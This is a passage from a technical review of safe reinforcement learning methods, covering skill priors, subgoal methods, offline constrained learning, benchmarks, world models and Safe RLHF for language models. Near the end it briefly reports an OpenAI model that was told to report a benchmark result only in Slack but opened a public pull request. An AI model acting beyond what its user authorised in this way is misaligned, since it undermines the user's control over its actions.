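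Removing the parts of SSkP one at a time gives clearer evidence that they help. On Ant and Hopper, the agent did worse when it drew 512 skills once and took the one with the lowest predicted risk, without refining the distribution it drew from. It did worse still without the risk predictor. Zhang and Guo report that the predicted risk fell over the six rounds of search on all four robots, but this shows only that the search finds skills the predictor rates as safe.

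The demonstrations were expensive to produce. They consisted of 100,000 transitions from an SMBPO agent that had already trained for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the online training in the comparison. The score leaves out any violations from that earlier training. With fewer demonstrations, SSkP's performance fell steadily:

| Share of the demonstrations | Transitions | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
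| All | 100,000 | 23.5 | 8.9 |
| Half | 50,000 | 19.3 | 8.0 |
| A fifth | 20,000 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| A tenth | 10,000 | 10.1 | 4.9 |

With a tenth of the demonstrations, SSkP scored below the other three methods in the main comparison on both robots. The experiments also provide little evidence about sparse rewards, because these robots earn reward throughout an episode for moving.

### Subgoals without demonstrations

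Some methods divide a long task into shorter parts without any recordings. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) found that methods designed to respect a cost limit during learning performed poorly on complex tasks with long episodes or sparse rewards. Their alternative, HiLiTE, uses several levels of decision-making and gives the lower levels an extra reward. To enforce the limit, it estimates how much cost the agent has already incurred. If the limit is 25 and the agent has used an estimated 15, it can incur another 10. They report that HiLiTE earned more reward and kept to its constraints better than earlier constrained and hierarchical methods on many benchmark problems.

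Angulo, Gorbov and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals*, combined a constrained learner with a second policy that proposes subgoals on the way to a distant goal. Their method, SPEIS, estimates the number of steps from the robot to a possible subgoal and from there to the goal, and tries to minimize the larger number. If the goal is 40 steps away, a subgoal halfway there scores 20, while one that splits the route into 10 and 30 steps scores 30. A collision counts as 100 extra steps, so SPEIS treats places that the robot often fails to reach safely as far away.

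During training, SPEIS moves the policy's action for the distant goal closer to its action for the subgoal. It also penalises time spent within 0.3 metres of an obstacle, using a Lagrange multiplier to weight the penalty. To learn more from sparse rewards, it replays failed attempts as if the place the robot reached had been its goal.

The table compares the success and collision rates of policies trained with SPEIS and with versions that lack one of its two parts. The first four rows are for robots in Safety Gym, and the last is for a simulated car that has to turn twice in narrow corridors.

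| Task | SPEIS | Subgoals without the constraint | Constraint without subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 92.5% / 2.5% | 88.6% / 11.1% | 53.6% / 3.5% |
| Car | 74.8% / 5.1% | 75.8% / 23.9% | 56.2% / 4.1% |
| Doggo | 79.2% / 5.8% | 74.1% / 20% | 2% / 10% |
| Sweep | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 47% / 0% |
| Narrow corridors | 84% / 2% | not given | 0% / 0% |

In the corridors, the constrained learner without subgoals never collided but also never reached the goal. With subgoals, it succeeded in 84% of the tests. On three of the four Safety Gym robots, the constraint reduced collisions by more than two thirds without much effect on success. CPO had collision rates of 27.5% to 32.5% on the same three robots, even though Angulo and colleagues gave it a more frequent reward.

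SPEIS learns from collisions during training, so the low collision rates of the finished policies do not mean exploration was safe. It also needs a cost signal at every step, which the designer based on whether the agent was too close to an obstacle. Such a cost is much easier to define for a car in a corridor than for a household robot.

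## Can a safe policy be learned from recorded data alone?

Skills and subgoals shorten the search for a reward, but the agent still acts while it learns and still causes violations. Offline reinforcement learning causes no violations during training because it trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded steps, without running the policy. Each step contains a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state.

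Learning from recorded data moves the risk to data collection and deployment. Whoever collects the data takes on some of the risk, because most offline methods need recorded violations. The rest comes at deployment, when the trained policy acts for the first time.

### Why the policy prefers what the data don't cover

Suppose recordings show cars taking a bend at 30 to 50 km/h. The faster cars earned more reward, and none of them skidded. A network trained on these data may well predict that a car at 90 km/h would earn even more reward without skidding. The policy chooses the action with the highest predicted reward, so it drives at 90 km/h. An online agent would skid at that speed and correct both predictions from the new data, but an offline algorithm gets no new data, so the errors remain.

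The error also spreads backwards, because an inflated estimate at the bend inflates the estimate for the approach to it. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) add in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the problem gets worse when the recordings come from several conflicting policies.

Errors in the cost estimates do more harm than errors in the reward estimates. Adding 5 to every reward estimate doesn't change which action looks best, but subtracting 5 from every cost estimate makes a policy with a true cost of 14 appear to meet a limit of 10. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) give this as a reason offline policies tend to be either unsafe or too cautious.

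An obvious remedy limits the cost with a Lagrange multiplier and adds a second constraint that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but the two constraints can conflict. If half the episodes come from a policy with an average cost of 10 and half from one with an average cost of 50, a policy that reproduces the data has an average cost of 30, which exceeds a limit of 20. Deleting the unsafe half would solve this but would also remove the behaviour that earned the most reward. When Xu and colleagues tested one such combination, the two multipliers kept rising in turn, and the constraint terms outweighed the reward in the training objective.

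### How CPQ handles unfamiliar actions

Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the method that Xu and colleagues introduced, has no separate closeness constraint. It treats unfamiliar actions as if they were unsafe:

1. Train a generative model on the recorded actions. The model encodes each action, given its state, as a probability distribution. An action counts as unfamiliar if this distribution is too far from a standard normal one.
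2. Train a cost critic on the recorded costs. Whenever the policy proposes an unfamiliar action, push its estimated cost up, to about 1.5 times the limit.
3. Train a reward critic that counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit. Otherwise the future counts as 0.
4. Train the policy to choose the actions with the highest reward estimates, again counting any action over the cost limit as 0.

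In the driving example, suppose the cost limit is 30. Taking the bend at 40 km/h has an estimated cost of 20 and an estimated future reward of 100. Taking it at 90 km/h has an estimated future reward of 140, but CPQ has raised its estimated cost to 45, which is over the limit. Suppose also that driving up to the bend earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the policy then takes the bend at 40 km/h, driving up to it is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. If the policy takes the bend at 90 km/h, driving up to it is worth only 1, because CPQ doesn't count the future reward of an action whose estimated cost is over the limit.

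Xu and colleagues tested CPQ on three simulated robots with a limit on motor torque, which has more to do with wear than with accidents. Each dataset had 2 million steps, half from a safe policy trained with CPO and half from a policy that earned more reward but broke the limit. CPQ stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the methods with two constraints. It was sometimes more cautious than necessary because it misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar.

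Their safety theorem shows that the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit. The true cost is guaranteed to be within the limit only if the critic doesn't underestimate it, and later tests suggest that the critic often does.

### How the Constrained Decision Transformer uses targets

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next action from recent states and actions and two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. Both numbers are known at every step of a recorded trajectory, so CDT can be trained by ordinary imitation, without estimating future costs. For example, the network learns what the recorded agent did when it went on to earn a reward of 80 with a cost of 10.

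After training, the user chooses targets for total reward and total cost. If these are 80 and 10, and the first step earns a reward of 2 and incurs a cost of 1, the targets for the next step are 78 and 9. The user can change the cost limit without retraining, which CPQ doesn't allow.

The network may be unable to meet both targets. If no recorded trajectory earned 80 with a cost of 10 or less, it could miss either one. Liu and colleagues therefore add relabelled copies of safe trajectories to the data. If the best recorded trajectory within the cost limit earned 60 with a cost of 8, they add a copy with its reward targets raised by 20 and its cost targets raised by 2. The network then learns to respond to the impossible targets with the best safe behaviour in the data, which prioritises staying within the cost limit over reaching the reward target.

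CDT was tested on five simulated robot tasks. In the table, a reward of 100 equals the best return in the dataset, and a cost of 1 is the limit.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 |
| CDT without randomness in its actions | 86.0 | 4.55 |
| Imitating only safe trajectories | 71.0 | 0.39 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 |

CDT stayed within the limit on all five tasks, but exceeded it on all of them without relabelling. The version without randomness had a high cost mostly because of one task.

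CDT can learn an unsafe policy from trajectories that were safe only by luck. Suppose overtaking on a blind bend gives a reward of 10 but ends in a crash one time in ten, while staying behind gives a reward of 6 and is always safe. Nine out of ten recordings of overtaking then show a reward of 10 and no cost. A user who sets those values as targets will get a policy that overtakes, and it will crash 10% of the time. Liu and colleagues filter out rare lucky trajectories, but that doesn't help here because most of the overtaking trajectories are lucky.

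### Results on the DSRL benchmark

The same group built a larger benchmark, DSRL, described in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). It contains more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, Bullet Safety Gym (which has similar tasks with shorter episodes) and the driving simulator MetaDrive. The group produced the data by training online algorithms, including CPO and Lagrangian methods, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They then removed trajectories with nearly the same reward and cost as many others. The datasets therefore cover a wide range of safe and unsafe behaviour, probably much wider than the logs of a machine in normal use.

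Seven methods were tested with three cost limits per task. Each table entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, where a cost of 1 is the limit. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each add a Lagrange multiplier to a method that keeps the policy close to the data. COptiDICE instead reweights the recorded steps to match a better policy.

| Method | Safety Gymnasium | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
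| Imitating all trajectories | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| Imitating safe trajectories | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

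Imitating safe trajectories was the only one of the seven methods with an average cost within the limit in all three suites. It met the limit on 31 of the 38 individual tasks, compared with 21 for CDT and 20 for CPQ. CPQ's 20 include all nine driving tasks, where it earned almost no reward. On one Safety Gymnasium task, its cost was more than 12 times the limit. All seven methods exceeded the limit on four tasks.

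Longer episodes seem to make the problem harder. The two robot suites have almost identical tasks in which a robot drives in a circle, but several methods met the cost limit only in the suite with shorter episodes. More data usually reduced the cost, though CDT did nearly as well with fewer trajectories. When Liu and colleagues relabelled some high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward, CPQ's performance fell sharply.

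### Staying inside a safe part of the data

Later methods come closer to combining the safety of imitation with higher reward. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) first trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with low expected cost. With a weighting parameter of 1, an action whose expected cost is 2 below the state's estimated cost gets about 55 times the weight of an action in the same state whose expected cost is 2 above it. A second network is then trained to maximize reward using only the model's most typical actions. SAFER limits its policy in a similar way.

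The reward-focused version of this method, LSPC-O, stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks in the main comparison. Its average reward and cost were 0.72 and 0.29 in MetaDrive, 0.40 and 0.27 in Safety Gymnasium, and 0.54 and 0.20 in Bullet Safety Gym. FISOR, which uses a diffusion model (a generative model that turns random noise into an action step by step) and is designed to avoid all violations, also stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks, but its reward was lower in every suite. The comparison omits ten DSRL tasks, including three of the four on which all seven earlier methods had failed. On two tasks where a robot car has to press buttons, LSPC-O stayed within the limit, but its reward was slightly below zero.

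Diffusion models can imitate varied behaviour well, but they are slow to run. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore use one only in training, to keep a simpler and faster policy close to the data. They report high reward and consistent compliance with cost limits on DSRL tasks. They also prove that the policy's cost can exceed that of the recorded behaviour by at most an amount that depends on how much the policy differs from that behaviour. At realistic settings, though, this bound is as loose as CPO's and doesn't exclude any possible cost.

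### When the recordings contain few violations

People who operate expensive or dangerous machines try to avoid violations while recording data. An operator may stop a robot just before it hits something, so the recording ends in a state that looks safe, even though the robot would have crashed without the operator's intervention. An algorithm that treats every recorded state as safe will learn to enter such states.

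Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, generate the missing violations in simulation. Their method, PROCO, needs safe recordings, a description of the constraint in words and, optionally, up to 100 unsafe steps:

1. A language model receives the description and the meaning of each state variable, and writes a cost function that is deliberately stricter than the constraint.
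2. PROCO checks the function against the data. It should flag every known unsafe step and an acceptable share of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model gets the results and tries again.
3. Several networks learn from the recordings how the environment responds to actions.
4. PROCO starts from recorded states, simulates short sequences of actions with some added noise, and keeps those that reach a state the cost function flags.
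5. A safety value function learns from these sequences which states lead to danger, and an existing offline algorithm uses it to train the policy. The reward estimates still come only from real data.

The strict cost function helps because the simulation becomes less accurate with every step. If the function flags states half a metre from a wall as well as collisions, the simulation needs fewer steps to show that a fast approach is dangerous.

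Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks. They first removed all unsafe steps from the DSRL data except 100 per task, which they used to check the cost function. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per episode.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost per episode | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.36 | 44 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 107 | 0 of 17 |
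| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 70 | 2 of 17 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 0.19 | 14 | 8 of 17 |

Policies that imitated data with no violations still averaged 44 unsafe steps per episode. FISOR and LSPC met the limit on every task in the earlier comparison but failed on almost every task in this one. The two tests use different tasks and limits, but the contrast suggests that much of these methods' safety depends on having violations in the recorded data.

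PROCO restored most of that safety but greatly reduced reward. On several tasks the safe policies earned almost no reward, and PROCO still averaged 6 unsafe steps per episode, far from the stated goal of none. When Xue and colleagues put all the unsafe data back, adding PROCO to FISOR still made FISOR safer but reduced its reward.

PROCO also assumes that somebody can describe the constraint in words and that the state variables are enough to check it. These assumptions are reasonable for a speed limit or a distance to an obstacle, but much harder to meet for the household robot that has to learn which objects it may drop, especially if it sees them only through a camera. Safety also depends on the choice of language model, and policies were less safe with DeepSeek R1 than with o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

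### What sparse rewards require of the data

An offline algorithm can't explore to find a reward that is missing from its data, so the data must contain either successful trajectories or pieces that the algorithm can combine into one. Suppose a robot must fetch a cup from a closed cupboard and earns a reward of 1 for success. In some recordings, it opens the cupboard in 20 steps and stops. In others, it starts at the open cupboard and takes the cup in 30 steps. No recording shows the whole task, so the algorithm has to combine the two parts.

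A critic can join the two parts if they share a state, here the open cupboard. Its updates pass the reward back through the second set of recordings and then the first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step towards the closed cupboard gets a value of about 0.6. Xu and colleagues hope to combine safe and unsafe recordings in the same way, using the safe parts of each. CDT has more difficulty because every recording that starts at the closed cupboard has a total reward of 0, so if the user sets a target of 1, the network has no example of how to begin.

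CPQ assumes that rewards are never negative and assigns a value of 0 to the future after an unsafe action. Some tasks with sparse rewards give −1 at every step until the agent succeeds, which makes that 0 better than any real outcome. For these tasks, the designer would have to give 0 until success and 1 on success instead.

Filtering for safety can remove most of the few successes. If 20 of 10,000 recorded episodes succeed and 15 of those include a violation, imitating only the safe episodes leaves five successes among thousands of failures. Published tests show little about how well any method works with so few successes, because many of the robots in them earn reward continuously, for example for running fast. If no recorded episode comes close to success, someone has to collect more data.

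## How do the approaches compare on data needed and on violations during training?

Approaches that need little data in advance usually lead to more violations during training. The figures in the table come from particular experiments, nearly all in simulation, so they indicate only rough magnitudes.

| Approach | What the designer supplies beforehand | Safety label | Online experience | Violations during training | What any guarantee rests on |
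|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | A cost function and a budget | A cost at every step | 1 to 30 million steps | Many, because the budget permits some and the agent often exceeds it | Small updates and accurate cost estimates |
| Safety critics | A practice environment or recordings of failures, though some methods start with neither | A mark on each failure | About 500,000 steps for a four-legged robot, after as much practice | Fewer than without a critic, with the highest risk early on | A critic that is accurate wherever the agent goes |
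| Barrier certificates | A description of unsafe states, a model or data to learn one, and often a safe starting policy | A formula, or examples of safe and unsafe states | 500 episodes for simulated vehicles | None in the tests of CRABS | A model with bounded errors and a certified set with no unsafe states |
| Skills | Recordings of related tasks, from hundreds to tens of thousands of trajectories | None for speed alone, a mark on every step for SAFER | 50,000 steps per new task for SAFER | 7 to 1,707 per task for SAFER | A model that rates every safe action above every unsafe one |
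| Offline learning | A large set of recordings, usually with violations in them | A cost at every step | None | None, but data collection and deployment carry the risk | Cost estimates that are not too low |

Only skills directly shorten the search for a sparse reward.

### Why published violation figures can't be ranked

Suppose a robot runs episodes of 1,000 steps and spends 20 steps in a forbidden area in one episode out of ten. A researcher could report this same behaviour as violations in 10% of episodes, unsafe states in 0.2% of steps, or an average cost of 2 per episode.

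A unit of cost also means different things in different tasks. In the *Safety-Gymnasium* suite (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a robot incurs a cost for entering a hazard, touching a pillar or displacing a vase, while in the speed tasks the cost depends on how fast it moves. For their physical race car, Vignola and colleagues measured the kinetic energy lost in collisions and set a limit of 15 per episode, so several light touches could stay within a limit that one hard crash would exceed.

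When a task ends the episode at the first failure, the failure rate per episode can hide progress. A walking robot that falls after 50 steps in every episode falls 2,000 times in 100,000 steps. If it learns to stay up for 500 steps, it falls only 200 times, but its failure rate per episode is still 100%. In tasks that continue after a violation, a robot stuck in a hazard for 100 steps adds as much to the count of unsafe steps as 100 separate one-step violations.

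Most published violation counts start with online training. They omit the search for CRABS's starting policy, the collisions people staged for Recovery RL and the 10 million training steps used to produce SSkP's demonstrations. Vignola and colleagues started from recordings of a policy that may have been unsafe in their simulated tests with neural networks. An agent may therefore stay within its budget from the first online episode because of earlier violations by another agent.

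A low violation count can also mean that the agent learned little, as with CPQ in the SSkP comparison. A more useful measure would be the number of violations before the agent first reaches a given level of performance and holds it.

### A full account of the data

A researcher could make these comparisons much fairer by reporting five quantities alongside the reward:

- Earlier steps, including those by other policies and other robots
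- Earlier failures in those steps
- Safety labels, and whether a person or a script supplied them
- Online steps
- Online violations, as a total for the whole of training

The table gives more detail on four methods. The CPO figures come from *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that includes the average cost per step over all of training. Multiplying this average by the number of steps gives the total cost.

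| Method and task | Earlier steps | Earlier failures | Safety labels | Online steps | Online violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, simple robot among hazards | 0 | 0 | 6 million, from the simulator | 6 million | Total cost of about 21,600, with no count of separate violations |
| SQRL, four-legged robot | 500,000 | Left out of the published rate | About 1 million, from the simulator | About 500,000 | Falls about 5% of the time |
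| CRABS, four small tasks | 100,000, plus 500 safe trajectories on two tasks | Left out of the published count | A formula for unsafe states | Four runs per task | 0 |
| SAFER, six grasping tasks | About 1 million per training task | Some, because the method needs unsafe examples | About 1 million per training task, from the simulator | 50,000 per task | 7 to 1,707 per task |

CPO's violations are the easiest to total because all its experience comes from the training run itself. Calculating the total for the other three approaches also requires knowing how many violations happened before the run.

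SQRL's rate can't be converted into a number of falls without knowing the episode length. If episodes averaged 1,000 steps, 500,000 steps would contain 500 episodes and about 25 falls. At an average of 200 steps, there would be about 125 falls. The practice phase probably added more, because an untrained robot falls often.

The figure of zero training violations for CRABS assumes that a safe controller is already available. Training one first is likely to cause violations during those 100,000 steps.

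SAFER's recordings can be reused for many new tasks, so any violations made while recording should be spread over all of them. Across the six evaluation tasks, SAFER had about 2,840 violations and learning from scratch had about 9,660, a difference of roughly 1,140 per task. If 1% of a million recorded steps were unsafe, the recordings would contain 10,000 violations, and SAFER would have to be used on about nine new tasks to prevent as many. The reduction per task could be larger, because the agent that learned from scratch almost never succeeded and would have needed more training. If all the recordings come from a simulator, the violations in them harm nobody and this calculation matters less.

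### What happens when methods share the same tasks

Shared benchmarks remove some of these differences. Ji and colleagues analysed 16 algorithms in 54 environments, with one or several agents. The algorithms include first-order, second-order, Lagrangian and projection methods, all forms of constrained optimisation. Studies from 2026, including SGPC by Liu and colleagues, still use tasks from this benchmark suite, so their results are easier to compare than those from custom tasks.

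GUARD compares a slightly wider range of methods, with five constrained optimisers and two methods that correct each action before the robot takes it. All seven build on TRPO, the unconstrained algorithm that CPO extends, and share its network size and most training settings. The target cost was zero.

The next table gives results for four robots that had to reach a series of goals among eight hazards. Each entry lists the final return, the final cost per episode and the total cost over training. The four-legged Ant trained for 30 million steps and the others for 6 million. The safety layer uses a learned linear estimate of how each action affects the cost.

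| Robot | TRPO, no constraint | CPO | Lagrangian TRPO | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2 / 7.5 / 40,000 | 25.9 / 3.2 / 22,000 | 25.5 / 2.5 / 20,000 | 19.1 / 3.5 / 34,000 |
| Drone | 19.6 / 1.7 / 7,000 | 18.4 / 1.0 / 6,000 | 17.5 / 1.0 / 6,000 | 11.0 / 0.2 / 2,000 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9 / 23.9 / 176,000 | 16.3 / 22.1 / 126,000 | 6.1 / 2.1 / 34,000 | 4.2 / 0.5 / 69,000 |
| Ant | 59.4 / 8.0 / 291,000 | 60.2 / 8.1 / 276,000 | 35.0 / 2.8 / 168,000 | 24.1 / 46.0 / 1,065,000 |

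No method reached zero cost with any of the nine robots that GUARD tested on this task. CPO was hardly safer than TRPO on the Ant. The Lagrangian method cut the total cost there by about 40%, but also cut the final return by about 40%.

For the arm, which method has the lower cost depends on whether cost is measured after training or over the whole of it. After training, the safety layer had a quarter of the Lagrangian method's cost, but its total over training was twice as high. Most of that total probably came from a warm-up phase in the first third of training, when the robot ran plain TRPO to collect data for the safety model. If the cost per step in this phase matched TRPO's average, the warm-up accounts for about 59,000 of the total of 69,000.

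The safety layer works well only when its linear estimate is good. It had the lowest cost on the drone and the arm, but on the Ant its final cost was almost six times that of TRPO. The other correction method, the unrolling safety layer, estimates future cost with a learned critic and shifts the action to reduce it. It cut the arm's final cost from 23.9 to 8.7 and kept most of the return, but on the Ant its cost was slightly higher than TRPO's. These mixed results may explain why Zhao and colleagues first say that the correction methods lower costs and later rank them last for safety.

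Each GUARD result averages only two runs, so small differences between results mean little. Each method's own settings were also tuned by hand, which can favour the methods that received more attention.

Differences in how algorithms are coded can also change results. *OmniSafe* (2023) addresses this with a modular framework that works with popular environments and supports distributed computing. Researchers can use it to run several algorithms under the same conditions, but they still have to decide what to count.

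None of these comparisons covers all five approaches. GUARD includes only on-policy methods that don't learn a model of the environment, so it leaves out offline learning and methods like CRABS. Luo and Ma compared a barrier method with safety critics and CPO, but only on four small tasks they chose for their own method.

### World-model methods

Agents can avoid some real trial and error by practising in a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, reward and cost. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, combined such a model with a cost budget. Before each action, the planning version of their method does the following:

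1. It compresses the current observation, which may be a camera image, into a short list of numbers.
2. It imagines many action sequences, some random and some from a policy trained to earn reward.
3. It estimates the cost of a whole episode by multiplying the average imagined cost per step by the episode length.
4. If enough sequences meet the budget, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise it ranks all the sequences by cost.
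5. It generates new sequences similar to the best ones, repeats the ranking several times and executes the first action of a final sequence.

If a 20-step sequence contains one unsafe step, the estimate for a 1,000-step episode is 50 unsafe steps, ignoring discounting. With a budget of 25, the planner would reject the sequence unless too few others passed. The estimate is crude, because one unsafe step doesn't mean the robot will take another every 20 steps, but it doesn't depend on a critic's prediction of the distant future, which may be wrong.

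Another version also subtracts a multiple of the predicted long-term cost when it ranks the safe sequences. Planning at every step is slow, so a further version trains a policy on imagined 15-step sequences, and the policy then acts without planning.

Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer reaches nearly zero cost on several Safety-Gymnasium tasks, including some where the agent sees only camera images. By contrast, they found that Lagrangian methods with a budget near zero often either break the constraint or fail at the task. SafeDreamer's result doesn't imply safe training, because its world model learns from the agent's own experience and can't reliably predict the cost of a collision unlike any it has recorded. The designer also has to supply the cost signal.

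To address the early phase, Vignola and colleagues first trained their dynamics models on recorded data. They tested SBSRL on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot, with 25 runs per task, five from each of five models trained on the same recordings. SBSRL stayed within its cost limit throughout online training. MBPO, a similar algorithm that doesn't account for uncertainty about safety, started from the same data but exceeded the limit on some tasks, so the recordings weren't enough by themselves. Requiring SBSRL's policy to meet the limit under all five networks in the ensemble seems to have helped.

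### Tests with an unknown constraint and a sparse reward

The benchmarks above mostly don't combine hard-to-specify constraints with sparse rewards. Safety-Gymnasium and GUARD supply a cost function, and GUARD's goal task also rewards the robot for getting closer to each goal.

Other experiments provide only part of this help. The TraCeS tests hid the constraint, but many had frequent rewards. Three of the ActSafe tests had sparse rewards but a known safety cost. The SAFER tests come closest to the full problem, although a simulator had labelled every step of the recordings.

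A benchmark designer could build a harder test from existing tasks. The robot would earn a reward only at the goal, and a labeller would give each trajectory one safety label. The simulator would record the true cost but hide it from the agent, so researchers could count every violation during training. They could also vary the number of labels and recorded successes to measure how much of each a method needs.

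### Choosing a method in three cases

When a robot has a good simulator, violations during training harm nobody, so the designer can use constrained optimisation and judge it by the final policy. The simulator also makes it practical to collect the large amount of experience this method needs. GUARD's runs took about seven hours for 6 million steps and 60 hours for 30 million. A physical robot working at 20 steps per second would need more than 17 days of continuous operation for 30 million steps, and all the violations during training would happen in the real world.

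If nobody can write the cost function, TraCeS can learn from people's judgements of simulated trajectories. When rewards are sparse, subgoals or skills are a better starting point than plain constrained optimisation.

The risk returns when training moves from the simulator to a real robot. Ji and colleagues expect more training to happen in the real world because some situations, such as people sharing control with a machine, are hard to simulate. If the designer can bound the simulator's error, a method like SBSRL can use the simulator as prior knowledge and continue learning carefully on the robot. Otherwise, the policy should stay fixed at first, with a safety filter or a person ready to intervene.

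When a machine's dynamics are known, a barrier certificate makes the best use of that knowledge. The engineer can calculate it before training and use it to filter every action from the first step, so the agent needs data only to learn the task. In the earlier car example, an engineer unsure whether the brakes provide 4 m/s² or only 3 should design for 3. At 8 m/s, this increases the required braking distance from 8 metres to 10.7, which costs some performance but keeps the car safe on the wet road.

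The engineer should also check whether the task needs reinforcement learning. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a test suite that compares reinforcement learning with traditional control and learning-based control on performance, data efficiency and safety. It gives algorithms access to the equations of motion and can disturb the control inputs, the measurements and the machine's inertial properties. The engineer could therefore use it to find out how wrong the assumed mass can be before the filter fails. According to Zhao and colleagues, the suite covers only very simple systems, such as a cart-pole and small drones.

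Kushwaha and Biron find that since 2017, research on these certificates has moved decisively towards methods that don't need a model of the system's dynamics. An engineer who has a reliable model may therefore find older methods more suitable. They may still need labelled examples of unsafe states, though, because knowing the dynamics isn't enough to tell which states are unsafe.

For a fleet with incident records but no model, offline learning is the natural start because the data already exists. The engineers need records of ordinary trips as well as incidents, since a critic trained only on accidents can't learn what distinguishes them from ordinary trips. They also have to preserve the true proportions. If 200,000 trips include 40 incidents, the incident rate is 1 in 5,000. A dataset with all 40 incidents and only 40 ordinary trips would make incidents look 2,500 times as common unless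 training corrects for it.

A cautious first policy would imitate the safe trips, or improve on them only with actions common in the data. A safety critic trained on the incidents could call a human operator when the risk rises. Records of operators taking over are valuable too, because they mark dangerous states that did not lead to accidents.

Another option is to train a world model on the fleet's records, as *VLM-SAFE* (2025) does for driving. Its model learns from recorded bird's-eye-view images, actions, rewards and costs. The policy then trains on drives simulated by the model, which include safety estimates. As with other offline methods, any manoeuvre missing from the records needs particular scrutiny.

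The fleet is large enough to test a new policy quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the policy has an incident in fewer than 1 in 5,000 trips, the engineers need about 15,000 trips without an incident. At 1,000 trips a day, that takes 15 days. But if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, those trips would produce 15 incidents on average, so a human should be ready to take over during the first trips.

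## Do these methods carry over to language models and AI agents?

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in some formulations, a whole response. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web or run code.

Developers train both language models and AI agents with reinforcement learning, and again safety constraints are hard to specify and rewards are sparse. "Harmless" is as hard to define for text as it was for the household robot. The same description of a poison could help a doctor treat a patient or help someone commit murder. Agents also have to stay within what their user has authorised, which users rarely spell out in full. IT Brief UK describes an OpenAI model that found an improvement while working on a public benchmark. It had been told to report the result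 only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the benchmark's public instructions and opened a pull request, a proposal to change a project's code. A rule against posting anything publicly would have prevented this, but it would also hinder an agent whose user wants the code published.

Rewards for agents are often sparse because the easiest thing to check about a long task is whether it succeeded. For example, a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls and then receive a single reward based on whether its program passes the tests.

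### How Safe RLHF turns human labels into a cost

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) asks people which of two responses they prefer and trains a reward model to predict their choices. One preference can mix two judgements. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two:

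1. Annotators mark a response unsafe if it poses a risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation or self-harm.
2. They compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harm comparisons and the safety labels.
4. The language model trains to earn a high average reward, while a Lagrange multiplier raises or lowers the weight of the cost to keep its average within a limit.

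The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale. The cost model gives a response with cost C a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) of being unsafe, which is 50% at a cost of 0 and about 5% at −3. The cost limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint to cover every possible response, but replaced it with a limit on average harmfulness because the stricter version is hard to guarantee. As with any limit on an average, the model can meet it and still give some very harmful responses.

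The reward and the cost arrive only at the last token, but every response gets a graded score, so the model never has to search for a first success. It can also already produce plausible text when training starts. A further penalty discourages it from straying far from the original model, much as SPiRL keeps an agent close to its skill prior.

Each prompt received three to six responses. If annotators compared every pair for both helpfulness and harm, they made 9 to 36 judgements per prompt, including the safety labels. The project employed 70 annotators, selected from about 200 candidates. When asked separate questions, they agreed with each other 69% of the time on which response was more helpful and 67% on which was safer, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

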